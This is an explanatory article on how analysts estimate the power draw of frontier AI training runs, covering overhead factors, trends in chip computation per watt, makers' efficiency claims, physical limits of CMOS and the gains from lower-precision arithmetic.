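# Energy efficiency of AI chips and whether power grids can support frontier training runs near 2030

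## How is the power draw of a training run worked out?

To train a large AI model, computers pass a vast body of text and other data through it, measure how far its predictions miss, adjust its internal numbers slightly and repeat. This takes thousands of AI chips running at once. These are processors made for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Chips have become steadily more efficient, but the computation used to train the largest models has grown faster, by about four times a year since 2018 according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the research institute Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US non-profit. The largest runs therefore need more power each year. They took a few megawatts around 2020 and more than a hundred in 2025, and developers are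 planning sites of a gigawatt and above. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, so it is unclear whether grids can support the largest runs near 2030.

Developers seldom publish the measured power draw of a training run, so analysts calculate it from the size of the run and the type of chip.

### Power and energy

Power, measured in watts (W), is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy, measured in watt-hours, is the total it uses over a period. An Nvidia H100, the chip used for many of the large models of 2024 and 2025, draws up to 700 W, so running it at that rate for an hour uses 700 watt-hours. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts.

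The average power a training run draws is its total energy use divided by how long it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours, about as much electricity as 29,000 American households use in a year. Supplying that energy evenly over a year would take 35 MW, while supplying it over 100 days would take 129 MW. Total energy determines the fuel burned and most of the bill, but power matters more for whether a grid can cope, because it determines how large the grid connection, the transformers and the power plants behind them must be.

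### The formula

The calculation starts from training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the run. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Recent frontier runs, which are among the largest of their time, take around 10²⁶ FLOP. Ostrovsky (2026) calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that everyone on Earth, doing one operation a second, would need about 400 million years to do that many.

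Dividing the training compute by the duration of the run gives the speed the whole cluster of chips must reach. Each chip has a peak speed in FLOP per second, but no run reaches it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, and EPRI gives 30–40% as typical for large runs. Multiplying a chip's peak speed by the utilisation gives its actual speed, and dividing the cluster's speed by that figure gives the number of chips needed.

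Each chip has a thermal design power (TDP), the most heat that its cooling can carry away, which serves as a proxy for the most power it can sustain. The number of chips times the TDP is the rated power of the chips alone. The site needs more than that, since it also has to run and cool everything around them, and the overhead factor is the ratio of power at the site boundary to the rated power of the chips. Put together:

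**power draw = (training compute × overhead factor) / (duration × utilisation × peak FLOP per watt)**

"FLOP per watt" measures a chip's energy efficiency and is short for FLOP per second per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so this equals FLOP per joule. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 700 W, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Shorter number formats raise the figure.

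Doubling the training compute doubles the power if nothing else changes. A run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips, so it draws half the power but uses the same energy. Higher utilisation also lowers the power by reducing the number of chips needed. It hardly changes each chip's peak draw, because a chip that reaches only 40% of its theoretical speed still draws close to full power much of the time.

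### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta disclosed more about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in July 2024, than most developers do about models of that size. Epoch AI estimates that the model's training run used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and took 72 days on 16,000 H100 GPUs.

At peak speed, 16,000 chips would do 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 10²⁶ FLOP over 72 days (6.2 million seconds). The cluster did 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so its utilisation was 40%. At 700 W each, the chips alone come to 11 MW. Epoch AI estimates 1,700 W per chip including supporting equipment, an overhead factor of 2.4, which brings the site to 27 MW. The formula gives the same result: (4 × 10²⁵ FLOP × 2.43) / (6.2 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.40 × 1.43 × 10¹² FLOP per joule) = 27 MW.

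The 40% can be checked against Meta's own figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a utilisation of 38–43% while the job was running, and useful training during more than 90% of the elapsed time. It also gives a slightly more precise figure for the compute, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 38% over the whole 72 days. That is about what one would expect from 41–43% with a tenth of the time lost to crashes and restarts.

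Lost time can have a much larger effect. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model with 70 billion parameters, trained at the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS with 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The main run used about 6 million chip-hours. If each chip peaks at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, like the H100, utilisation was 31%. The developers estimate that a realistic schedule, with failures and downtime, is 90 days on 4,096 chips. That is nearly 9 million chip-hours, which lowers utilisation to 21%. The lower figure is the right one for the formula when the duration is measured in calendar days.

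### Where the overhead comes from

More than half of the 27 MW in the Llama estimate does not reach the AI chips, and that share is the least certain part of the calculation.

Part of the overhead is inside the server. Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight chips (GPUs) with a combined rating of 5.6 kilowatts (kW), but the whole server is rated at 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per GPU. The difference goes to the ordinary processors (CPUs) that coordinate the work, to memory, network cards and fans, and to losses in the power supplies. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports measurements for servers with older 400 W GPUs: the GPUs took about two-thirds of the power, the CPUs 11.2%, and voltage conversion 9.6%. Those servers therefore drew about 1.5 times as much power as their GPUs, well below the 1.82 times implied by the H100 ratings. The GPUs differ,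 but a server's rating is also the sum of every component's maximum draw, and the components probably do not all reach their maximums at once.

Outside the servers, a training run also needs power for storage, management computers and the network switches that connect the servers. The building adds cooling and further electrical losses. Engineers express the building's share as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power of a data centre divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the power reached the computing equipment. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates an average PUE of about 1.14 for American sites that house AI equipment. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and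 colleagues, 2025) points out that fans inside a server count as computing equipment, so PUE leaves out some of the cooling.

Estimates for the H100 differ in which parts of the power draw they include and what values they use for them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method behind its dataset of AI supercomputers, multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to get the power of the whole system, then multiplies the result by the PUE.

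| Estimate | Watts per H100 | Overhead factor | Site with 16,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, server rating only | 1,275 | 1.82 | 20 MW |
| Epoch AI, dataset method with a PUE of 1.14 | about 1,450 | 2.07 | 23 MW |
| EPRI, large cluster | 1,500 | 2.14 | 24 MW |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 1,700 | 2.43 | 27 MW |

Epoch AI's analysts contributed to every row, so the rough agreement between the rows is weak evidence. The 1,500 W figure has some outside support, since xAI's Memphis site had a peak capacity of about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, or about 1,500 W each.

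Newer chips come in liquid-cooled racks, such as Nvidia's GB200 racks. Epoch AI calculated the power overhead for GB200 racks in December 2025. For each watt the GPUs draw, the server draws 1.53 W. Other computing equipment raises the total to 1.74 W (a factor of 1.14), and the building raises it to 2.44 W (a factor of 1.4), so the GPUs get about 40% of the site's power. Epoch AI rounds the overall factor to 2.5 when it estimates the power needed by all AI chips sold.

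With liquid cooling, the server's part of the factor fell from 1.82 to 1.53, but the total barely changed, from 2.43 to 2.44. The total stayed high because it includes a PUE of 1.4, which is for maximum load. The Berkeley figure of 1.14 is an average over the year, and using it would give the same rack a factor of 2.0. Both PUE figures can be right, because a grid connection has to carry the highest load, while the yearly average is the better guide to energy use. The 1.4 is the mean of two industry figures, 1.44 and 1.35, and Epoch AI warns that chiller efficiency varies by up to a factor of two.

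### Rated peak, actual peak and average

The formula uses rated power, but real servers draw less than their ratings. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, ran a stress test on an eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The highest draw was 8.4 kW, or 82% of the server's 10.2 kW rating. Newkirk and colleagues combined the Brookhaven data with published benchmark runs on several servers and found that even demanding training work averaged no more than 76% of the rating. Estimates based on ratings were off by 27–37%, compared with 11% for a model they fitted to the measurements. However, these were benchmark jobs on small systems, and the Brookhaven data have only one reading every five minutes, which may hide short peaks. Individual chips can also exceed their TDP. *Characterization of Large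 Language Model Development in the Datacenter* reports that between an eighth and a fifth of the GPUs in its older clusters were drawing more than their rated 400 W, and some drew 600 W.

If the 76% held for a whole site, the Llama cluster would have averaged about 21 MW during training, compared with its rated 27 MW. Interruptions lower the average further. Smith and colleagues calculate the average by weighting the power draw of busy and idle servers by the time spent in each state. They assume that training servers are busy 80% of the time and that an idle server still draws 20% of its rated power. (They call the 80% "utilization", but it is a share of time and is unrelated to the 40% above.) If a busy server draws 76% of its rated power, the average is 65% of the rating.

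The draw also changes from second to second because the chips in a training run work in step. They all compute, then all exchange results, and power falls during the exchange. An H100 drops from 700 W to about 100 W when idle. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing in grid demand at 667 W per chip, including losses in the power supply. For 100,000 chips, that would be 67 MW if they all stopped completely. The cycle can repeat every one to ten seconds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a similar effect in a much smaller cluster at Meta, with instant fluctuations "on the order of tens of megawatts" when all chips paused to save their progress, or when a job started or stopped.

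Grid planners still use the rated peak because the connection must hold if the load reaches it. Here, "power draw" means that peak unless the text says otherwise. Smith and colleagues estimate, however, that data centres on average use only about half of the grid capacity they have requested, because of spare equipment and maintenance.

### When the run is over

A training run lasts a few months, but a utility that connects a cluster for one should expect to serve it for years. Chips are too expensive to leave idle, so owners move them to the next model, to smaller experiments or to answering users' requests. EPRI therefore treats the demand of large clusters as roughly continuous. According to Ostrovsky, final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development compute at each of three companies, including OpenAI. The rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

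### Draws up to 2025

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Draw, Epoch AI | Draw, EPRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 4.8 MW | – |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 19 MW | 22 MW |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 22 MW | – |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 110 MW | about 150 MW |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | – | about 150 MW |

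From GPT-4 to Grok 3, compute rose about seventeenfold and power six- or sevenfold. Power rose less mostly because chips became more efficient and runs lasted longer. The two columns differ by up to a third. EPRI's figures for Grok are the peak capacity of the Memphis site, and the cluster there accounted for 5% of the local utility's peak demand.

The Grok 4 entry is the least certain. xAI was doubling the number of chips at the site to 200,000 in the first half of 2025, and EPRI could not establish how many were running when xAI trained the model. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, which is equivalent to 100,000 chips running for 102 days or 200,000 running for 51. The larger number of chips would use the same total energy but draw twice the power. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Larger runs may well have taken place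 since, at companies that no longer publish enough information to work out the power draw.

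## How fast do AI chips gain computation per watt, and how long can that last?

In the formula for power draw, doubling a chip's peak FLOP per watt halves the power a given run needs. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain are near either 26% or 40%. Over five years, these rates compound to factors of 3.2 and 5.4, so the same run would need about 70% more power on the slower trend.

### Two measured trends

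The slower figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which collected the specifications of 47 accelerators used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023. It divided peak speed by TDP for the 43 chips where this was possible, then fitted an exponential trend. Efficiency doubled every 3.0 years (2.7–3.3), growing 26% a year (23–29%). A larger set of 1,948 graphics processors of all kinds gave a similar doubling time of 2.7 years.

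The faster figure is based on nine widely used AI chips. EPRI estimates that computation per watt across these chips grows 40% a year (30–60%), doubling about every two years. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) reports the same rate for leading GPUs and TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, an overview page with entries up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40%. All three sources use Epoch AI's data, so they do not independently confirm the rate.

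EPRI attributes the gap to the choice of chips. The set of 47 is statistically firmer, but many of those chips were never the first choice for a large training run, and the leading chips may have improved faster than the rest. Another of Rahman's analyses, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (2024), gives this explanation some support. Across AI hardware in general, 16-bit speed per chip rose 36% a year, so if power per chip rose at all, efficiency across that broad group grew more slowly than that. But the 36% excludes the additional gain from matrix units, the circuits that perform most of the computation in training.

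The two trends also measure different arithmetic, which probably matters more. The 26% is for 32-bit numbers on a chip's general-purpose cores, while Rahman's 40% is for 16-bit numbers on matrix units. On an H100, the matrix units are about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as the general-purpose cores are at 32 bits, so the older measure misses most of what the chip can do for AI.

The introduction of matrix units was a one-time gain, however, and a trend that includes it will overstate the pace since. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a paper on the cost of storing AI-generated content, puts the energy that Nvidia's data-centre chips need for 10¹² 16-bit operations at 14.14 joules for the P100 (2016), 1.28 for the A100 (2020) and 0.44 for the B200 (2024). Efficiency rose elevenfold, or 82% a year, between the P100, which had no matrix units, and the A100, which had them. It then rose 2.9-fold,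 or 31% a year, from the A100 to the B200. A single line fitted through the whole period gives about 45% a year, which is too low for the first half and too high for the second. EPRI's nine-chip series may include part of the early jump, because the text says it starts in 2019 but the chart's caption says 2016.

Speed per chip is a poor measure of efficiency. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while power doubled only about every 15 years. Together, those rates would imply that efficiency rose 55% a year. But the power trend starts in the mid-2000s, and most of the increase in power is recent. Nvidia's leading chip went from 400 W in 2020 to at least 1,800 W in 2026.

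### The record chip by chip

The table below uses makers' specifications to check efficiency gains at a fixed precision of 16 bits. It uses "dense" speeds, which count every multiplication. Makers often also quote a "sparse" speed, which is twice as high because it assumes that half of the values are zero. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis of Nvidia's newest system, that programmers mostly ignored the sparse feature because forcing values to zero reduced accuracy.

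| Chip | Launched | Peak speed, 16-bit (10¹² FLOP per second) | Rated power | FLOP per watt (10¹²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 W | 0.78 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 990 | 700 W | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 W | 2.25 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 1,400 W | 1.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 1,800–2,300 W | 1.7–2.2 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 2,500 | 1,400 W | 1.8 |
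| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 5,000 | undisclosed, probably above 2,000 W | probably below 2.5 |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | about 600 W (unofficial) | about 3.8 |

The chips' speeds are more certain than their power ratings. Rubin's speed is Nvidia's own figure, but its power rating comes from Chu and colleagues. AMD lists a speed for the MI455X but no power. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* infers more than 2,000 W per chip from the draw of AMD's 72-chip Helios rack. StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* gives that draw as 225–245 kW, or 3,100–3,400 W per GPU including the rack's other components. The MI355X's 1,400 W was already nearly double the power of its 2023 predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Instinct MI355X accelerator will reportedly consume 1,400 watts*.

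EPRI reports a 62% efficiency gain from the H100 to the B200, but its own inputs give 59%. The B200 is 127% faster and its power rating rises from 700 W to 1,000 W, so efficiency rises by a factor of 2.27 × 700 / 1,000 = 1.59. The chips shipped about two years apart, which makes the gain 26% a year, matching the slower trend. Google's efficiency rose faster, with EPRI putting the TPU v6 at 67% above the TPU v5e, which became available 13 months earlier.

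Nvidia's chips stopped gaining 16-bit computation per watt after the B200. Rubin is nearly 80% faster than the B200, but its power rating is 80–130% higher. Even the table's figure of 2.2 for Rubin is probably too high, since a chip limited to 1,800 W is unlikely to sustain its top speed. Over the six years from the A100 to Rubin, 16-bit computation per watt grew 14–19% a year, slower than both published trends.

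Chu and colleagues report that the matrix units in Nvidia's Rubin are twice as wide as those in Blackwell (the generation of the B200 and B300) for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, but no wider for 16-bit numbers. Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200, the version of Blackwell that Nvidia sells in racks, in the shorter formats, but only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits. AMD also favored shorter formats: the MI455X is four times as fast as the MI355X at 8 bits and twice as fast at 16. Developers who keep training in 16-bit arithmetic therefore cannot count on new Nvidia chips to increase computation per watt by 40% a year.

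The rate of improvement is harder to determine for Google's chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that performance per watt rose about 30-fold over five generations and eight years, or 53% a year. But Ironwood is the first of these chips with 8-bit arithmetic, and the paper's figure for performance per chip, a hundredfold rise, compares Ironwood's 8-bit speed with the TPU v2's 16-bit speed. If the 30-fold figure also compares 8-bit with 16-bit speed, the gain at 16 bits is half as large, about 15-fold, or 40% a year.

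The 600 W rating for Ironwood comes from a survey of chip designs, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), not from Google. If the rating is right, Ironwood does much more computation per watt than any other chip in the table, but if it draws 1,000 W, it matches the B200.

### Where the gains come from

A chip uses most of its energy to charge and discharge the capacitances of its transistors and the wires between them. Each charge takes energy proportional to the capacitance and to the square of the voltage, so a designer can save energy by making the parts smaller, lowering the voltage, or doing the same arithmetic with fewer charges.

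Smaller transistors need less charge to switch, and they sit closer together, which shortens the wires. The shorter wires now matter more, because a wire's capacitance per centimetre hardly depends on how thin it is. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, find that this capacitance stayed near 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. They cite a 2004 measurement in which wires already took about half of the switching power, and they think wires now take most of it.

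Matrix units save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. An ordinary processor core fetches an instruction, decodes it, finds the numbers, and then does one or a few operations. A matrix unit does those steps once for hundreds or thousands of multiplications.

AI chips still have plenty of overhead that could be removed. Ho and colleagues divide the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of 16-bit operations it completes per clock cycle and get 148,000 transistors per operation. If a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, the figure is about 49,000, roughly ten times the 4,800 or so they estimate a bare 16-bit multiplier needs. The extra transistors provide control logic, storage and other support for the multipliers. Specialisation can reduce this overhead further, but makes the chip less useful for other work.

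The third saving comes from moving data over shorter distances. Ho and colleagues collect typical energy costs for modern chips, here in picojoules (pJ, a trillionth of a joule):

| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit FLOP | about 0.15 pJ |
| Moving one bit across the chip | 0.6 pJ |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5 pJ |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1–10 pJ |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes 80 pJ, as much energy as about 530 operations. An H100 at full speed and full power uses 0.71 pJ per FLOP in total, so by these figures arithmetic accounts for about a fifth of the energy.

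Chips reduce the energy used to move data by using each number many times after fetching it, which suits matrix multiplication, and by keeping memory close to the processor. Current AI chips have stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the processor. AMD went further with the MI455X. According to StorageReview, AMD bonds the computing dies directly on top of the cache, and the chip fetches a block of data once and sends it to every unit working on the same matrix. Google's 2026 chips, the TPU 8t and 8i, have the network connection on the same chip as the processor. Vahdat says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that this significantly reduces the power needed to move data between chips.

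The remaining way to improve efficiency is to lower voltage and clock speed, which customers partly control. A faster clock generally needs a higher voltage, so the last increments of speed use the most energy. Rubin comes with two standard settings, 1,800 W for the best performance per watt and 2,300 W for the most speed. Chu and colleagues report that the higher setting raises the power of the whole rack by 20% and its performance by much less. Several large cloud companies and AI developers already run their GPUs below the maximum, partly because they are short of power.

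Running chips slower means buying more of them for the same work, and chips cost much more than the electricity they use. Ho and colleagues put an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, against about $3,000 for five years of electricity at full power. At those prices, it makes sense for a chipmaker to accept higher wattage for a faster chip, as Nvidia and AMD have both done. A developer that cannot get more power at any price could instead buy more chips, run each one slower, and get more computation from the same grid connection.

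### Why makers announce much larger gains

Nvidia's and AMD's own efficiency figures are far above anything in the table. In *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, Nvidia claims an improvement of 1,000,000 times over six generations of chips, including up to 50 times from Hopper (the H100's generation) to the B300 and up to 10 times more from Blackwell to Rubin. In the table, peak 16-bit FLOP per watt rises by a factor of 1.3 from the H100 to the B300 and hardly changes from the B200 to Rubin.

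The larger numbers are for inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, and are measured in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per second per megawatt rather than in computation per watt. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters involved from memory. Its arithmetic units sit idle for much of that time. Serving many users together lets the chip use each read for more tokens, but every user then waits longer.

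Faster memory and faster links between chips can multiply the output at a given response speed even if peak FLOP per watt stays the same. New software and shorter number formats add to the gain.

The claimed gain also depends on the required response speed. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Nvidia claimed a 10-fold advantage for Rubin over the previous rack, rising to 30-fold as the required speed per user increased. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the test used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with very long inputs. Inference performance does improve faster than arithmetic performance, even if the most favorable comparisons exaggerate the difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

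Training is different because a model processes many tokens at once, so each memory read supports far more arithmetic. EPRI also considers peak performance the right basis for comparing chips in large training runs, because developers optimise those runs heavily for performance. It sets aside Nvidia's earlier claim that the B200 is 25 times as efficient as the H100 at certain inference tasks.

For training, Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a model of 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200. Each Rubin GPU needs more power, though. Chu and colleagues put Blackwell chips at 1,000–1,400 W. If a Blackwell chip draws 1,200 W and a Rubin chip draws 1,800–2,300 W, using a quarter as many GPUs cuts total chip power by a factor of 2.1 to 2.7. That is a large improvement for one generation, but it is a projection for one type of model, and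 most of the gain probably comes from shorter number formats.

Nvidia now also gives a site-level figure for Rubin of 40,000 GPUs in 100 MW, or 2,500 W per GPU with everything included. If each GPU is rated at 1,800 W or more, the overhead factor (total power divided by the GPU's rated power) would be at most 1.4, compared with the 2.44 that Epoch AI calculated for GB200 racks. Better cooling explains some of the difference, since Nvidia gives a PUE of 1.1 for Rubin.

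The rest appears to come from counting power differently. If the computing equipment still needs 1.74 W for each watt of GPU power, as in a GB200 rack, a Rubin site would need about 3,450 W per GPU. But Nvidia also expects to fit up to 40% more GPUs under the same power limit by smoothing and managing their draw. Dividing 3,450 W by 1.4 gives about 2,460 W. On this reading, most of the apparent drop in overhead comes from planning for the GPUs' combined draw under management instead of the sum of their ratings. This lets a developer with a fixed grid connection install more GPUs, but it does not reduce the energy per FLOP by the same amount.

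AMD aims for its racks to be 20 times as energy efficient in training and inference by 2030 as they were in 2024, which would require a gain of 65% a year. It estimates that it had reached 4 times the 2024 level by mid-2026. The measure combines computing speed with memory and network performance, and AMD modelled part of the 2026 result because final product data were missing. AMD says that 4 times is more than double the historical trend for that point, which implies a trend of less than 2 times in two years, or about 40% a year at most.

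In AMD's example, two racks in 2030 would replace 570 from 2024 and use a twentieth of the electricity. Each new rack would do 285 times the work of an old one and draw about 14 times the power. Even if AMD meets its goal, the building and the grid connection would have to deliver far more power to each rack.

Google's claim is the closest to the measured trends. Vahdat says Google's data centres deliver six times as much computing power per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier, a gain of 43% a year. That gain includes improvements in cooling and the rest of the building, and may also reflect a change of number format. Google also says the TPU 8t and 8i have up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt, but a single "up to" figure covering both a training chip and an inference chip is too imprecise to add to a table of 16-bit speeds.

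### How far current technology can go

Computers have become more energy-efficient since the first electronic machines, but the pace has slowed. Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, described a doubling of operations per joule every 1.5 years. Ho and colleagues cite that rate for 1946 to 2000 and a doubling time of 2.7 years since then. This slowdown reduced the gain over five years from about tenfold to 3.6-fold.

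For decades, engineers could lower the voltage each time they made transistors smaller, and both changes saved energy. In the 2000s this stopped working well, because transistors at lower voltages don't switch off properly and leak current. Supply voltages are still around 0.7 V. The 26% trend for AI chips is close to the slower, post-2000 version of Koomey's law.

A physical lower bound comes from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat. Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 K:

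**1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit**

An H100 uses 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP, about 250 million times the bound of k_B T ln 2 for one bit. Ho and colleagues give the bound as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which omits the factor ln 2, but the difference is negligible beside the other uncertainties in their estimate.

The comparison overstates the room for improvement because one operation involves many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a very efficient 4-bit multiplication switches about 30 transistors. They assume that this number grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplication would switch about 480. The H100 would still use half a million times as much energy per operation as 480 switches at the Landauer bound.

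No conventional chip could work at the Landauer bound of k_B T ln 2. In the simplest model, random heat motion carries a bit over an energy barrier E with probability exp(−E/k_B T). For a barrier of k_B T ln 2, that probability is one half, so the stored bit would be useless. Reliable switching needs a much higher barrier, and conventional chips lose the stored energy as heat with every switch. Ho and colleagues therefore assume between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, roughly 10 to 350 times the bound.

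They use this to estimate a ceiling for CMOS, the transistor technology in practically all digital chips. In their model the energy of one 4-bit operation has two parts:

**energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)**

The researchers left out leakage after calculating that it would be negligible. They gave each quantity a range, from the best that engineers might achieve to a modest improvement on today. The numbers of switches and wires each range from 30 to 3,000, the average wire length from 12.5 to 190 nanometres, and the voltage from 0.1 to 0.6 V. They then drew random values from these ranges many times and looked at the spread of the results.

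The central estimate of the efficiency ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule. Dividing by 16, the square of the fourfold increase in bit length, gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule at 16 bits, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the ceiling could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of the H100 | Years of growth at 26% a year | Years of growth at 40% a year |
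|---|---|---|
| 41 (one standard deviation below) | 16 | 11 |
| 207 (central estimate) | 23 | 16 |
| about 1,040 (one standard deviation above) | 30 | 21 |

Counting from the H100's launch in late 2022, chip efficiency would reach the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling around 2038 if it grows 40% a year, or around 2046 if it grows 26% a year. At the faster rate, it would reach the low estimate around 2033. EPRI also expects that theoretical limits won't constrain efficiency for at least another decade. The CMOS ceiling is therefore no reason to expect efficiency gains to end before 2030.

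The estimate covers only current types of chips. It excludes analogue and optical computing, chips that calculate inside the memory, and reversible logic, which recovers part of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. Any of these might exceed the estimate, but they would need a substantial hardware redesign, so they are unlikely to matter for training runs around 2030.

### Whether data movement binds earlier

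The ceiling is optimistic about the energy needed to move data. Ho and colleagues based their estimate of the shortest possible wires mainly on those inside the arithmetic unit. They did not count the energy of fetching numbers from memory or sending them to other chips, although their own table shows that these operations use the most energy.

A rough calculation for the H100 shows how memory's energy use could limit efficiency gains. The chip's memory can deliver 3.3 terabytes per second, which at 5 pJ per bit takes 132 W, or 19% of the chip's 700 W. If memory's energy use per computation stayed the same and every other part of the chip needed no energy, efficiency could rise at most 5.3 times. Starting from late 2022, efficiency would reach that limit after about seven years of 26% annual growth, around 2030, or after about five years of 40% growth, around 2027.

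This estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the memory always runs at full speed, that the energy needed to read a bit never falls, and that future chips will need as many bits per FLOP as the H100 can supply. In practice, large matrix multiplications use each number many times. Bigger caches and shorter connections also reduce the energy spent moving data.

Memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's 2023 analysis found that bandwidth doubled every 4 years and 32-bit speed every 2.3 years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* puts the doubling time for memory size and bandwidth at 3.3–3.4 years, more than twice the doubling time for 16-bit speed. Each generation of chips has therefore had to do more arithmetic on every number it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. If the software cannot manage that, utilisation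 falls and the run needs more chips than peak FLOP per watt would suggest.

Rubin reverses this at 16 bits, with nearly six times the H100's memory bandwidth and four times its speed. Nvidia specifies a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, which at 5 pJ per bit would take 768 W, or 43% of the chip's lower power rating. The newer memory probably needs less energy per bit, so the true share should be smaller, but the extra bandwidth still uses power that could have gone to arithmetic.

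Traffic between chips adds to the problem. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025), a survey of AI computing systems, concludes that designers can keep raising the total speed of linked chips, but that maintaining their energy efficiency is far harder. Frontier runs depend heavily on the links between chips because they use tens of thousands of chips or more.

Data movement will probably slow gains in computation per watt well before they reach the CMOS limit. The slowdown could begin before 2030, but it may not show up in peak FLOP per watt, because chipmakers can raise that figure by adding multipliers even when memory can't deliver data fast enough to keep them busy.

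## How much does lower-precision arithmetic add?

A developer can also get more computation from each watt by using fewer bits per number. On most chips, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the peak speed at the same rated power, and going from 8 to 4 at least doubles it again. The benefit depends on whether a model still trains well at the lower precision, and each change of format gives only a one-time gain.

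### What a number loses

Computers hold the numbers used in training in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, some bits give an exponent, and the rest give the mantissa, which holds the significant digits:

**value = ± mantissa × 2^exponent**

The mantissa normally lies between 1 and 2, so 5.3 is written as 1.325 × 2². Adding exponent bits widens the range of sizes a format can represent, and adding mantissa bits puts the values closer together.

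BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has as many exponent bits as the 32-bit format FP32 but a much shorter mantissa. FP8 comes in two versions, each named for its number of exponent and mantissa bits. The table shows 5.3 rounded to the nearest value in each format.

| Format | Sign / exponent / mantissa bits | 5.3 becomes | Error | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 5.3000002 | 0.000004% | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
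| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 5.3125 | 0.24% | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 / 4 / 3 | 5.5 | 3.8% | 448 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 / 5 / 2 | 5 | 5.7% | 57,344 |
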